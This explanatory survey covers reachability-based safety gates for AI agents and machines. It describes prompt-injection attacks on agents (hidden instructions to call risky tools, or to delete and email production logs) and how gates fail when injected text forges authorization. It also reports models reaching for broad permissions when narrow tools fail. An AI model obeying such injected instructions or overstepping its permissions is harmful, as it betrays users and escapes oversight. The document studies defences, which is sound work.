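Whether an analyst can ignore deletions depends on the definition of a leak. Harrison and colleagues ignored them when analyzing systems whose commands each perform only one operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that this step was wrong, but repaired the proof and confirmed its conclusion. Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks if it enters a cell that lacked it immediately before. Deleting a right and granting it again therefore counts as a leak, even though nobody gains anything new. Tripunitara and Li prefer to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. That question is also undecidable in general, but the fast procedure can ignore deletions without missing such a right.

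An agent that can create other agents and pass its rights to them brings a system closer to the undecidable case. A designer can avoid this by fixing the number of agents in advance or limiting which rights they can pass on.

### Showing a tool only when the task requires it

A tool that an agent needs only occasionally can be made available at those times instead of being removed permanently. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which recalculates before every step which tools the agent can see. The method is meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The agent cannot follow a hidden instruction to use a tool that is unavailable at that step.

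Their model also consists of facts and tools, and no tool deletes a fact. Each tool has a risk level, and tools of medium or high risk also have a list of authorization facts, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. Before each step, the gate works as follows:

1. It finds the route to the user's goal with the lowest score. The score is the number of calls plus λ times the total risk, where a medium-risk tool counts 1 and a high-risk tool counts 4.
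2. It selects the tools on that route that the agent could call now.
3. It hides any risky tool whose authorization facts are missing.
4. If no tool is left, it shows the lowest-risk trusted tool that can supply a missing authorization. If there is none, it asks for human help.

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark, RiskGate, with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. Of its 182 tasks, 80 include a risky tool that looks useful before the agent has authorization to use it. For each of the 80, they wrote three versions of an injected instruction, which makes 240 attacks. In the main test, a scripted agent obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the tool. All the methods in this table completed every task:

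| Tools that the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| All tools with their preconditions met | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

With λ at 0.5, the gate still blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 89 percent of the tasks. The low penalty led the gate to select short routes through risky tools, which it then had to hide.

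Iyer and Babu compared the last two methods again on seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. Every model made the attacker's call in 25 percent of trials under the shortest-route method and in none under the new gate. The models also completed all the tasks that needed a risky tool. The gate increased the average number of tokens, the units of text that models process, by about 17 percent.

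The identical results for all seven models are probably due more to the test's design than to the models. The shortest-route method exposed the attacker's chosen tool in 20 of the 80 tasks, and the test software forced models that supported forced tool choice to choose one of the visible tools. Since the method shows very few tools at a time, a model may have had no harmless alternative. The experiment supports the claim that an agent cannot call a hidden tool, but gives little evidence about how well these models resist injected instructions.

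The gate also depends on where the authorization facts come from. When Iyer and Babu let the injected text write the authorization into the state, 25 percent of attacks succeeded, the same rate as without the authorization check. The other attacks still failed, apparently because the tool was not on the route to the user's goal.

An agent can easily obtain some of the benchmark's authorizations with its own tools. Reading a file gives it approval to delete that file, and reading an email can confirm a recipient. Iyer and Babu specify that these facts come from verified metadata or the user, not from the text of the message. Even so, an authorization the agent can obtain this way only adds a step to the chain. A gate makes an outcome unreachable only if none of the agent's chains can produce the condition that opens it. The manager's consent in the ordering example meets this condition because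 no tool creates it, but it would no longer do so if a supplier's web page could write "consent" into the agent's records.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the gate does not prevent misuse after a legitimate authorization. Once the agent can see the email tool, for example, injected text might still change the contents of the message. The gate also fails if someone labels a dangerous tool as low-risk. Iyer and Babu wrote all the tasks and attacks themselves and have not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark.

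### Permissions that combine across agents

Dividing tools among several agents does not necessarily limit what they can do together. Suppose one agent has *search*, *draft* and *pay*, while another has *approve*, *edit-settings* and *auto-approve*. Neither can complete a payment alone, but together they can if both can access the order file. An analyst can detect this by pooling all the agents' tools and running the fast procedure once. The result is an outer approximation, since the agents may never cooperate.

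Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each user or program only the permissions its task requires, can miss these combinations. He draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. Parisel looks for three dangerous patterns:

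- An agent that can approve access to a resource influences the agent that would use the access.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that approves it.
- A chain of influence connects parts of the company that its policy keeps separate.

In a hypothetical company, one agent asks another to release something, and the second agent decides after reading evidence that the first wrote. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately might not reveal that the first agent can influence the decision.

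To keep the graph manageable, Parisel includes an arrow only if the two agents' resources are far enough apart in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is

F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth, in the organization chart, of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. With an F of 1.75, a resource in Finance and one in Engineering are 0.22 apart, while resources in different sections of Finance are only 0.05 apart. Parisel sets the threshold at 0.22 in his example.

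That threshold would miss the two ordering agents if both worked only in Finance, even though together they can use auto-approval to pay without the manager's consent. Lowering it would catch them but also add arrows between many harmless pairs. Pooling the tools avoids this problem because it does not depend on the organization chart, but it requires the analyst to know every tool's preconditions and effects. Parisel's method needs less detail and may be more practical as a first screen for a large company, though he has not tested it on real agents.

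### Actions that only prepare for others

Calling *edit-settings* lets the agent bypass the manager. A monitor that checks only payments and messages would not flag the call, because it spends no money and sends nothing outside the company.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, argue that actions that change what an agent can do need the same control as actions with immediate outside effects. In their example, an agent installs a payment connector and attaches a credential for deploying software, without using either. They would require a decision before any change to the agent's tools, permissions or connections, or to the set of running agents. The decision, its record and the change must form one indivisible step, so that no change takes effect unrecorded. They apply the same rule to policy changes that let an agent do more within a fixed number of steps H.

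The limit H matters because an agent's own action can bring an outcome closer but can never add to what the agent can eventually reach. Anything it can reach after the action was already reachable before, by taking that action first. Without the manager's consent, the ordering agent is five calls away from payment at the start and four calls away after it edits the settings. If H is 4, payment enters the reachable set when the agent makes that edit. An outsider, such as an administrator who installs a new tool, can enlarge the agent's reachable set over any horizon.

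Romanchuk and Bondar's rule for structural changes is deliberately broad, covering harmless changes and even the removal of a tool. A busy system could generate more requests than people can review carefully. Comparing the reachable facts before and after each change would let reviewers concentrate on the changes that bring a dangerous outcome closer. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure how many reviews the rule would require.

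### Limiting the length of a chain

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a limit on how many actions an agent can take before a person has to intervene. Regulators often judge a model's risk by the computation used to train it, which Osogami considers inadequate for agents that gain much of their ability from reasoning while they work. He also argues that methods such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are impractical in the open world because nobody can observe its full state, while an agent's actions are much easier to record.

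Under the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions from any normal starting state carry very little risk. Developers would give a regulator the proposed limit, the evidence for it and a list of the permitted actions. They could count only actions that affect the outside world.

The ordering agent shows why test results for shorter sequences may not hold for longer ones. None of the 1,296 possible sequences of four calls leads to payment without the manager's consent. A developer could test them all, find no unauthorized payment and raise the limit to five calls. The agent could then search, draft, edit the settings, auto-approve and pay without the manager's consent. Testing every sequence would also be difficult with 100 tools, because there would be 100 million sequences of four calls.

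A limit of four calls might not be safe either if it resets with each task. The agent could switch on auto-approval during one task, then search, draft, auto-approve and pay during the next. Osogami asks for evidence from the starting states that people normally encounter without the agent, which leaves out states created by the agent's earlier work. A developer can fix this by restoring the settings after every task or by also testing from the altered states.

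If the tools' preconditions and effects are known, the fast procedure gives a better basis for the limit. Each pass requires at least one call, so a fact that first appears in the fourth pass takes at least four calls to reach. A limit of three calls is therefore guaranteed to prevent payment from this starting state, but it would also prevent payments with consent.

Osogami would count the actions in several agents' joint work, but he has no solution for agents that happen to help one another without coordinating. He also leaves open how to make an agent stop reliably at its limit. He presents the proposal as a starting point for further research.

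### What permissions allow and what an agent manages to do

The fast procedure determines an agent's *permitted reach*, the outcomes that its tools and permissions allow. Policy writers use the related term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities available to an AI system. An agent's *achieved reach* is the part of its permitted reach that it finds and uses, which varies greatly between agents with identical permissions.

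In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and every tool was sufficient for the task. The researchers also made some of the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. They counted how often, within five turns, a model used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

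Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B but below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Tool failures made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. A test in which every tool works at the first attempt would therefore underestimate how often this model uses its broader permissions.

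An agent's ability also affects its achieved reach. Suppose a model fails in every attempt to break into a test network, and a newer model with the same tools and starting access succeeds every time. The break-in was already possible when the older model was tested, so its failures showed only that it had not found a way in. If the test network had no active defenders, the newer model's success would not show how often it could break into a defended company.

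Achieved reach can grow quickly as models improve because a long chain succeeds only if every step does. An agent that completes each of five independent steps half the time finishes the chain in about 3 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it finishes in about 59 percent. Jha and colleagues calculate an intruder's chance of success by treating an attack graph as a Markov decision process, a model in which actions can have uncertain results. This calculation can help a defender decide which route to close first, but the probabilities need updating whenever a more capable agent appears.

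A proof about permitted reach does not become outdated in this way, but it holds only if its list of tools is complete. An unknown software flaw is in effect a tool the designer never listed, and a capable agent may find it.

Designers can prepare for this by adding hypothetical tools to the model and running the procedure again. Suppose the ordering agent lacks the manager's consent and the designer has removed *edit-settings*. A flaw that let the agent switch on auto-approval would make payment reachable again, but not if the designer had removed *auto-approve* instead. A flaw that let the agent forge an approval would make payment reachable despite either measure. Removing *pay* would still prevent payment, provided the agent has no other access to the company's money.

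## Reachability filters for language models

Removing *pay* from the ordering agent makes payment unreachable, but some systems need the actuator that could do harm. A language model that drives a car, for example, must be able to steer. For such systems, researchers have built filters that leave the actuator in place and change only the commands that seem to lead to harm. To choose those commands, they ask the backward question from control theory: from which states can the system still avoid failure?

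### What plays the part of the state

A language model writes one token at a time. In the simplest formulation, the state is the text so far, the control is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the dangerous set D as the harmful texts, which stay harmful whatever follows. A classifier or a human moderator decides which texts belong to D.

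With this definition, the answer to the forward question is uninformative because, as Nazeri and colleagues point out, the probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero. D is therefore almost always reachable, and only the probability varies. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability by building a tree of a model's most likely continuations and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models. All four refused every request when they always chose the most likely token, yet the harmful continuations had a probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B and only 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B.

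Both methods examine only part of the tree. If the classifier is right, they give lower bounds on the probability of harm, so they can prove that harm is reachable but not that it is unreachable. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) likewise treats a correct answer that a limited search fails to find as unobserved rather than impossible.

The backward question is also trivial for plain text, because a filter that controls every token can always end the answer before it becomes harmful. The question becomes useful if the filter has to predict what the model will write, or if the state includes something, such as a car, that keeps moving when the model stops writing.

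| Setting | State | Control | Dynamics | Dangerous set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Text so far | Next token | Append the token | Harmful texts |
| Internal steering | Numbers inside the model | A push added to those numbers | The model's own processing | States that a classifier labels harmful |
| Agent | The agent's record of recent observations and actions | The agent's next action | The outside world's response | Bad outcomes, such as a crash |

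### Pushing on the internal state

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) developed BRT-Align, a filter that steers a language model internally. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers. The state is the list that layer 20 produces for the latest token, and the control is a second list that the filter adds to it. The model always chooses the most likely next token.

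A separate classifier, trained on tweets, estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The safety margin is 0.5 − c, so D contains the states where c is at least 0.5. A small network then learns to predict V, the lowest margin that the answer will reach. It trains on the model's own answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with each answer labelled by the classifier. The main version learns V backwards along each answer, using a discounted form of the value function equation. A simpler version learns to predict only the classifier's output for the finished answer.

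Karnik and Bansal define their backward reachable set as the states from which every control leads to failure, but the value function V they train assumes that nobody intervenes. V ≤ 0 therefore predicts that the answer will become offensive if left alone, though intervention might still prevent it. The state V uses is also incomplete, because the model's next token also depends on stored information about earlier tokens. For these reasons, V does not bound what the model can do.

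The filter does nothing while V is above a threshold. Otherwise, it samples random pushes up to a maximum size and applies the one with the highest predicted V.

When monitoring Llama2-7b, the main version of BRT-Align flagged 98 percent of the answers that became offensive and 25 percent of those that did not. Two earlier control-based methods did much worse, as one flagged almost every answer and the other almost none. Offensive answers are uncommon, however, and if they make up 10 percent of all answers, about seven in ten of BRT-Align's alarms will be false. Karnik and Bansal report that the alarm comes 7 to 10 tokens early on average.

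The steering tests covered five models and three datasets: BeaverTails, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. The filter was trained only on BeaverTails. The second and third columns below cover only prompts that originally produced offensive answers, and the last two cover all prompts.

| Model | Corrected by the better earlier method | Corrected by BRT-Align | Offensive answers without steering | Offensive answers with BRT-Align |
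|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 48% | 73% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 69% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 54% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The overall improvement is smaller than the correction rates suggest. Correcting 67 percent of gpt-oss-20b's offensive answers should reduce their share from 1.9 percent to about 0.6 percent, but the share fell only to 1.7 percent. The other models show a similar gap. Steering may have made some harmless answers offensive. Differences between the datasets could also explain part of the gap, and the figures for all prompts come from a single training run.

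A more basic problem is that the same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results. The experiment shows that steering can produce answers this classifier rates as inoffensive, but it gives weaker evidence that those answers were safe. The classifier would probably also rate polite instructions for making a weapon as inoffensive.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that strong pushes can move a model away from its natural internal states, garble its text and exploit flaws in the evaluator. BRT-Align allows very strong pushes. For Qwen2-1.5B the maximum push size was 100, while the largest internal state that Karnik and Bansal measured at layer 20 of that model had a size of only 80. They measured coherence by the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, which was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for the earlier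 methods. In one Llama2-7b example, the steered answer avoids a violent scenario by asking how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm, but say their method works with any classifier. They suggest gentler filters to improve coherence, and say high-stakes uses would need tests against attackers who adapt to the filter.

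Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, use a gentler filter. They train a function b that should be positive at safe internal states and negative at unsafe ones. If b signals danger, the filter finds the change u that is closest to the model's own change since the previous token and satisfies

∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0

where h is the internal state and α sets how strongly the filter corrects it. A formula gives the answer directly, which makes steering 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method. Tran and colleagues report far fewer successful attacks across four model families and ten kinds of attack, with little loss of ability on standard tests. They state that the guarantee holds only if b captures the intended meaning of safety. Their labels make this uncertain, because every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even if the harm appears only in the last sentence.

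### Replacing an action instead of refusing

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define danger by what happens in the world rather than by the text. They argue that refusing to act is not always safe, since a car whose driver stops responding can still hit something. Their filter, ReGuard, therefore replaces a dangerous action with a better one.

ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, retrained in a simulator. It learns to give each possible action a score Q, its prediction of the smallest safety margin the agent will have if it takes that action and then acts as safely as it can. If the agent's proposed action has a positive Q, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest Q. ReGuard needs no access to the agent's internal workings, so the same filter can protect different models.

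In the first task, a car moves at a constant 10 metres per second along a track with two obstacles. Every half second, a model reads a description of the scene in words and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Pandya and colleagues first let each filter drive by itself:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
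|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, with labels from the exact filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| One-step training, with a language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two one-step drivers differ only in the judge used to assess their actions during training, and using the better judge nearly doubled the success rate. ReGuard did well without such a judge because it learned directly from crashes. Its lead over GPT-5 and GPT-4o is little evidence of how it would compare with current models, which are much stronger.

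ReGuard was less reliable at identifying unsafe actions. It had flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which it then tried and failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover. For a hazardous actuator, this is the worse kind of error because the filter intervenes too late or not at all.

They then used ReGuard to protect three Llama models of different sizes and compared it with LlamaGuard, a filter that blocks unsafe outputs, which they had retrained for driving. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with every model. LlamaGuard had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act, and a real drive would not end there. Giving LlamaGuard a recovery driver barely helped, because LlamaGuard had learned to detect only actions that cause a crash on the next step. By then it was often too late to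 turn, just as a shutdown came too late for the tank holding 37 cubic metres.

In the second task, the agent has to get the total cost of a shopping cart down to $50 or less by checkout. It can remove at most five items, so it has to remove the expensive ones. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts and the untrained Llama-3.2-1B with five, but a difference of two carts is very weak evidence that either one is better than the untrained model.

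In the third task, the filter advises a driver played by another language model. With ReGuard intervening when needed, the crash rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. For a more stubborn driver, who did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent. These tests measure persuasion more than foresight, because Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action and it only had to phrase the advice.

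Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard, like most systems based on deep learning, has no guarantees, but they note that filters which only block outputs have none either. They add that ReGuard's training approximates the optimal safe controller and that statistical tests could certify the result afterwards. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines learned filters with one such statistical technique, which adjusts a threshold as errors occur. Like Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty, this technique makes corrections only after an error. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that ReGuard needs a reliable simulator and works for only one definition of safety at a time.

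### Stating the danger in words

A filter that accepts its safety rule in ordinary language would not need new training for every rule. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built one for simulated robot arms. It receives camera images, the arm's position and an instruction such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle", and replaces actions whose predicted safety is too low. They tested it on 50 scenes per task:

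| Task | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a surface | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions but made the robot much less useful, especially for wiping. It was better at enforcing an order for stacking blocks. With three blocks, the robot picked up only correct blocks in 80 percent of runs with the filter and in no runs without it.

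The filter responded to the words rather than avoiding every object. In a separate test of the block-placing task, the robot hit the named object in 26 percent of runs and touched an unnamed one in 74 percent. When Tabbara and colleagues replaced the objects with ones the filter had not seen in training, collisions with the named object doubled to 52 percent in block-placing and rose from 38 to 56 percent in wiping. The new objects were still household items on a table, so a larger change could reduce performance further.

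Labeling violations was the other weak point. Tabbara and colleagues hoped that a vision-language model could judge when a rule had been broken, but the most accurate of the eleven they tried, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56 percent of violations. Four models detected none or almost none, yet scored about 50 percent overall because half the test images showed no violation. The researchers therefore trained the filter with exact distances from the simulator, which are not available in a real kitchen. They conclude that such models could help label training data but cannot yet define the dangerous set, and that their filter does not guarantee compliance.

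Some filters also depend on a learned simulator. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes robot filters that learn V inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. If the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome, V can be wrong in the same way.

### A filter with a proven bound

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter that doesn't use neural networks. It represents an agent's situation with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. For each combination of facts, the filter lists the permitted actions, which always include halting and handing over to a person.

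The filter comes with an upper limit on the probability of harm, calculated from logs of past runs. Let B_t(s) be the limit with t steps left in state s. It is 1 if harm has occurred and 0 after a halt, and otherwise

B_t(s) = max over a, max over q, of Σ q(s′) B_{t−1}(s′)

Here a ranges over the permitted actions and q over all the outcome probabilities consistent with the logs. The first maximum covers the worst possible agent, and the second covers the worst plausible environment. The limit therefore holds for any language model behind the filter, so a company can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

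The set of plausible q shrinks as the logs grow. If an action has m possible outcomes and n recorded uses, the probabilities in q can differ from the recorded frequencies by a total of at most

β = √( (2/n) ln( (2ᵐ − 2)R/δ ) )

where R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes and 1 − δ is the confidence. With two outcomes, 4,000 uses, 100 pairs and 95 percent confidence, β is about 0.064, so each probability is known to within about 3 percentage points. If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the calculation treats every listed outcome as possible with any probability.

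This treatment of rare actions prevented harm in a simulated file system. The logs came from a careful agent that never did anything dangerous. One filter treated the recorded frequencies as exact, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and a hostile agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2 percent of the state-action pairs, and the hostile agent caused no harm.

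The filter was also tested with a scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, each at two settings. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. The 7-billion-parameter model caused harm in 21 percent of runs without the filter and in none with it, and it completed 55 percent of its tasks either way. The 3-billion-parameter model completed 3 percent of its tasks without the filter and 39 percent with it. This model tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation, and when the filter blocked the change, it went back to get the confirmation. None of the 1,050 filtered runs ended in harm.

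The proof holds only if the list of each action's possible outcomes is complete and the facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test that can expose a poor set of facts but cannot prove that a set is adequate. The limit can also be well above the true risk. In a small grid world with known probabilities, it averaged 7.4 percent when the true worst-case risk was 0.8 percent. One filter blocked about half of the available moves.

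### Correcting actions or removing the actuator

The value functions learned for language models, like those for vehicles, give neither an outer nor an inner approximation, and they may be wrong in many states of a new environment. Removing an actuator, such as an agent's access to a payment account, does not depend on predicting the model's behaviour, so an error in V cannot restore that access.

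In the shopping task, a fixed limit would be much simpler than a filter. A payment gateway that rejects any order above $50 would prevent overspending from every starting cart, whereas ReGuard failed with one of the eight. The gateway would not remove items to bring an order under the limit, so some orders would fail at checkout. A designer could use both, with the limit to prevent overspending and the filter to complete more orders.

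No such limit would work for the car. Removing the steering would cause crashes, and capping the steering angle would also weaken emergency turns. Correcting individual actions is therefore most useful when the system needs the actuator constantly and stopping is dangerous. ReGuard's crash rate of 18.8 percent is still far too high for a public road, and Pandya and colleagues say they are not proposing that language models drive cars.

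A language model can usually stop generating text, and Karnik and Bansal mention halting or asking a person as simple alternatives to steering. Halting cannot produce garbled sentences, but a monitor that flags a quarter of harmless answers would interrupt people often.

The file system falls between these cases. The agent must change a production file after getting confirmation, so it needs both the permission tool and the write tool, but using them before confirmation causes harm. Removing either tool would make the job impossible. Baheri and Wei's filter only has to block the permission tool until confirmation arrives. The filter works here because a few facts can describe the danger.

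Many harms are harder to describe. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that safeguards can cover many situations weakly or a few strongly. Their system uses a second model to check and redirect replies over whole conversations. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They give no absolute guarantee, because the system cannot be sure of a person's state and social norms are hard to turn into exact rules.

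A filter restricts only people and programs that cannot bypass it. BRT-Align runs alongside models whose weights anyone can download, so a user who wants offensive text can switch it off. A missing tool or a limit enforced by the bank also restricts someone who has full control of the model.

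## Gates on physical infrastructure and societal-scale hazards

Some researchers want to build limits into machines that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips. These limits would bind every user, like the one a bank enforces. It is less clear that reachability analysis can support them than that it can support limits on a tank or a satellite. Engineers can list a tank's actuators and model its dynamics, but a pandemic spreads through a society, which nobody can model as accurately and whose actuators include other people's laboratories.

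### Machines that check before they act

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that dangerous machines should operate only under "provable contracts". A provable contract is a formal rule about what a device may do, enforced by secure hardware that checks each action before the device carries it out. It is therefore a gate, meant to make a breach physically impossible rather than leave a court to punish it afterwards.

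In a DNA synthesiser, the gate could work like this:

1. The user submits a sequence with a certificate, such as a digital signature from a body that has reviewed the sequence.
2. A protected chip inside the machine checks the certificate.
3. If the certificate is valid, the chip switches on the parts that assemble the DNA. Otherwise they stay off.
4. If sensors detect tampering, the chip erases its cryptographic keys and the machine stops working.

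A drone could likewise need a signed flight plan before take-off, and a data-centre chip could refuse to run any program without a certificate.

The guarantee has two parts. The first is a proof that the checking program follows the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro rely here on proofs being easy to check, even when they are very hard to find. They mention a 300-line proof checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as people choose the rule and the AI cannot alter the checker. AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs since 2023, which strengthens this part of the proposal.

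The second part is a proof that the device, with its physical wires, valves and chips, cannot act without the program's approval. This part is much less developed. Tegmark and Omohundro list it as an open problem because the proof would have to bound the errors that arise from using a formal model to represent a physical device.

They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the group would meet a gate at every stage, from the design software and the chips that run it to the synthesiser and the drones. Any one working gate would block this plan, so the others provide redundancy. The first gates would go on nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, and the next on AI chips and the factories that make them.

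To detect tampering, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, electric fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and a network through which devices can warn one another. A laboratory could also destroy its dangerous samples if someone breaks in. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could trigger such defences deliberately to disable equipment. A system that destroys samples is a hazardous emergency actuator, like the vent on the chemical tank, because people could die if a false alarm destroyed samples that a vaccine team needed during an outbreak.

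### What a proof about a machine covers

Critics of provable contracts begin by objecting that a proof about a model may not hold in the world. For example, engineers have proved that the software in a Mars lander is free of certain bugs, but those proofs do not cover a faulty transistor or show that the craft will land safely.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is nevertheless indispensable. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument is sound for a fixed formal description of a device, but the theorem does not show that the description is complete. A synthesiser could be provably safe under a description that omits its maintenance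 port, yet unsafe in a laboratory where someone uses that port.

Critics also doubt that anyone can define harm precisely enough. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on people. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A sequence that is harmless in one use may also be dangerous in another.

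Physical attack is another problem, because even with a perfect proof about a design, the owner has to know that the actual machine matches it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. They propose securing the factories and designing hardware that is easy to inspect. Critics reply that inspections would have to be thorough and continual, and that inspectors with that much access could become a security risk.

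Defenders of provable contracts reply that the proposal only needs the synthesiser to refuse sequences without a valid signature, not to work out whether a sequence is harmful. A committee or a government database can decide what to sign. Biohazard laboratories already need committee approval for risky work, while anyone can buy a synthesiser without such controls.

This reply largely answers the objection about modelling the human body. It moves the definition of harm from the machine to the people who sign, who can make mistakes but can also use judgement. It does not remove the problem of physical attack, although tamper sensors can make known attacks harder. Much of the disagreement disappears once the claims are separated:

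| Claim | What it depends on | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The checking program approves only signed sequences | The program and the signature scheme | Yes, assuming that nobody can forge or steal a signature |
| This machine makes only sequences that the program has approved | The hardware as well, and its resistance to tampering | Only for a model of the machine and a stated range of attacks |
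| This machine will not make listed sequences | The signers as well, and the method of comparing sequences with the list | Only if every signature follows an exact comparison with the list |
| Nobody can obtain a listed sequence | Every machine, supplier and existing sample in the world | No |
| Nobody can cause a pandemic | All of the above, every other way of causing one, and biology | No |

The first three claims are useful even though they are much weaker than the last. Tegmark and Omohundro go too far when they describe machines that would not operate without "a proof of safety", because proving that a job has a valid signature does not prove that its product is safe. Similarly, a manufacturer might prove that a drone's software rejects unsigned flight plans, but not that a signed flight will hurt nobody.

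A proof that a system follows a rule also does not establish that the rule is adequate. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that prevented an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A flawless proof that the missiles would launch only with the correct code would have offered little protection against anyone who guessed it.

### Affordances

An AI system does not need a synthesiser of its own if it can pay someone who has one. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave a useful vocabulary for this in a 2023 framework for auditing AI. It starts from a system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities available to it, and distinguishes three kinds of capability:

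- Absolute capabilities are what the system could do if it had whatever affordances it needed.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present capabilities to gain new affordances.

A model without a calculator may be able to browse the web and find one, so using a calculator is among its reachable capabilities. Chains of tool calls let the ordering agent switch on auto-approval in the same way, but on the web, the list of tools has no clear boundary. If a system can send messages and spend money, its reachable capabilities include many services that people sell, and an audit that lists only the tools its developer installed will miss them.

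Apollo's 2025 report on loss of control applies this to policy. It is concerned with situations in which an AI system has the means to cause severe harm, so that a malfunction or a misaligned goal would be enough to trigger it. Researchers can try to change the system's capabilities and inclinations, but both are hard to measure. The report therefore recommends acting on three things outside the model:

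- the deployment context, meaning where and for what purpose people use the system
- its affordances
- its permissions, meaning what it has authority to do with them

A hospital could use a model to summarize research but give it no access to the equipment that doses patients. If the model did need the equipment's readings, the hospital could let it read them but not change the settings. Hospitals can set limits like these now, even if no one understands the model's goals.

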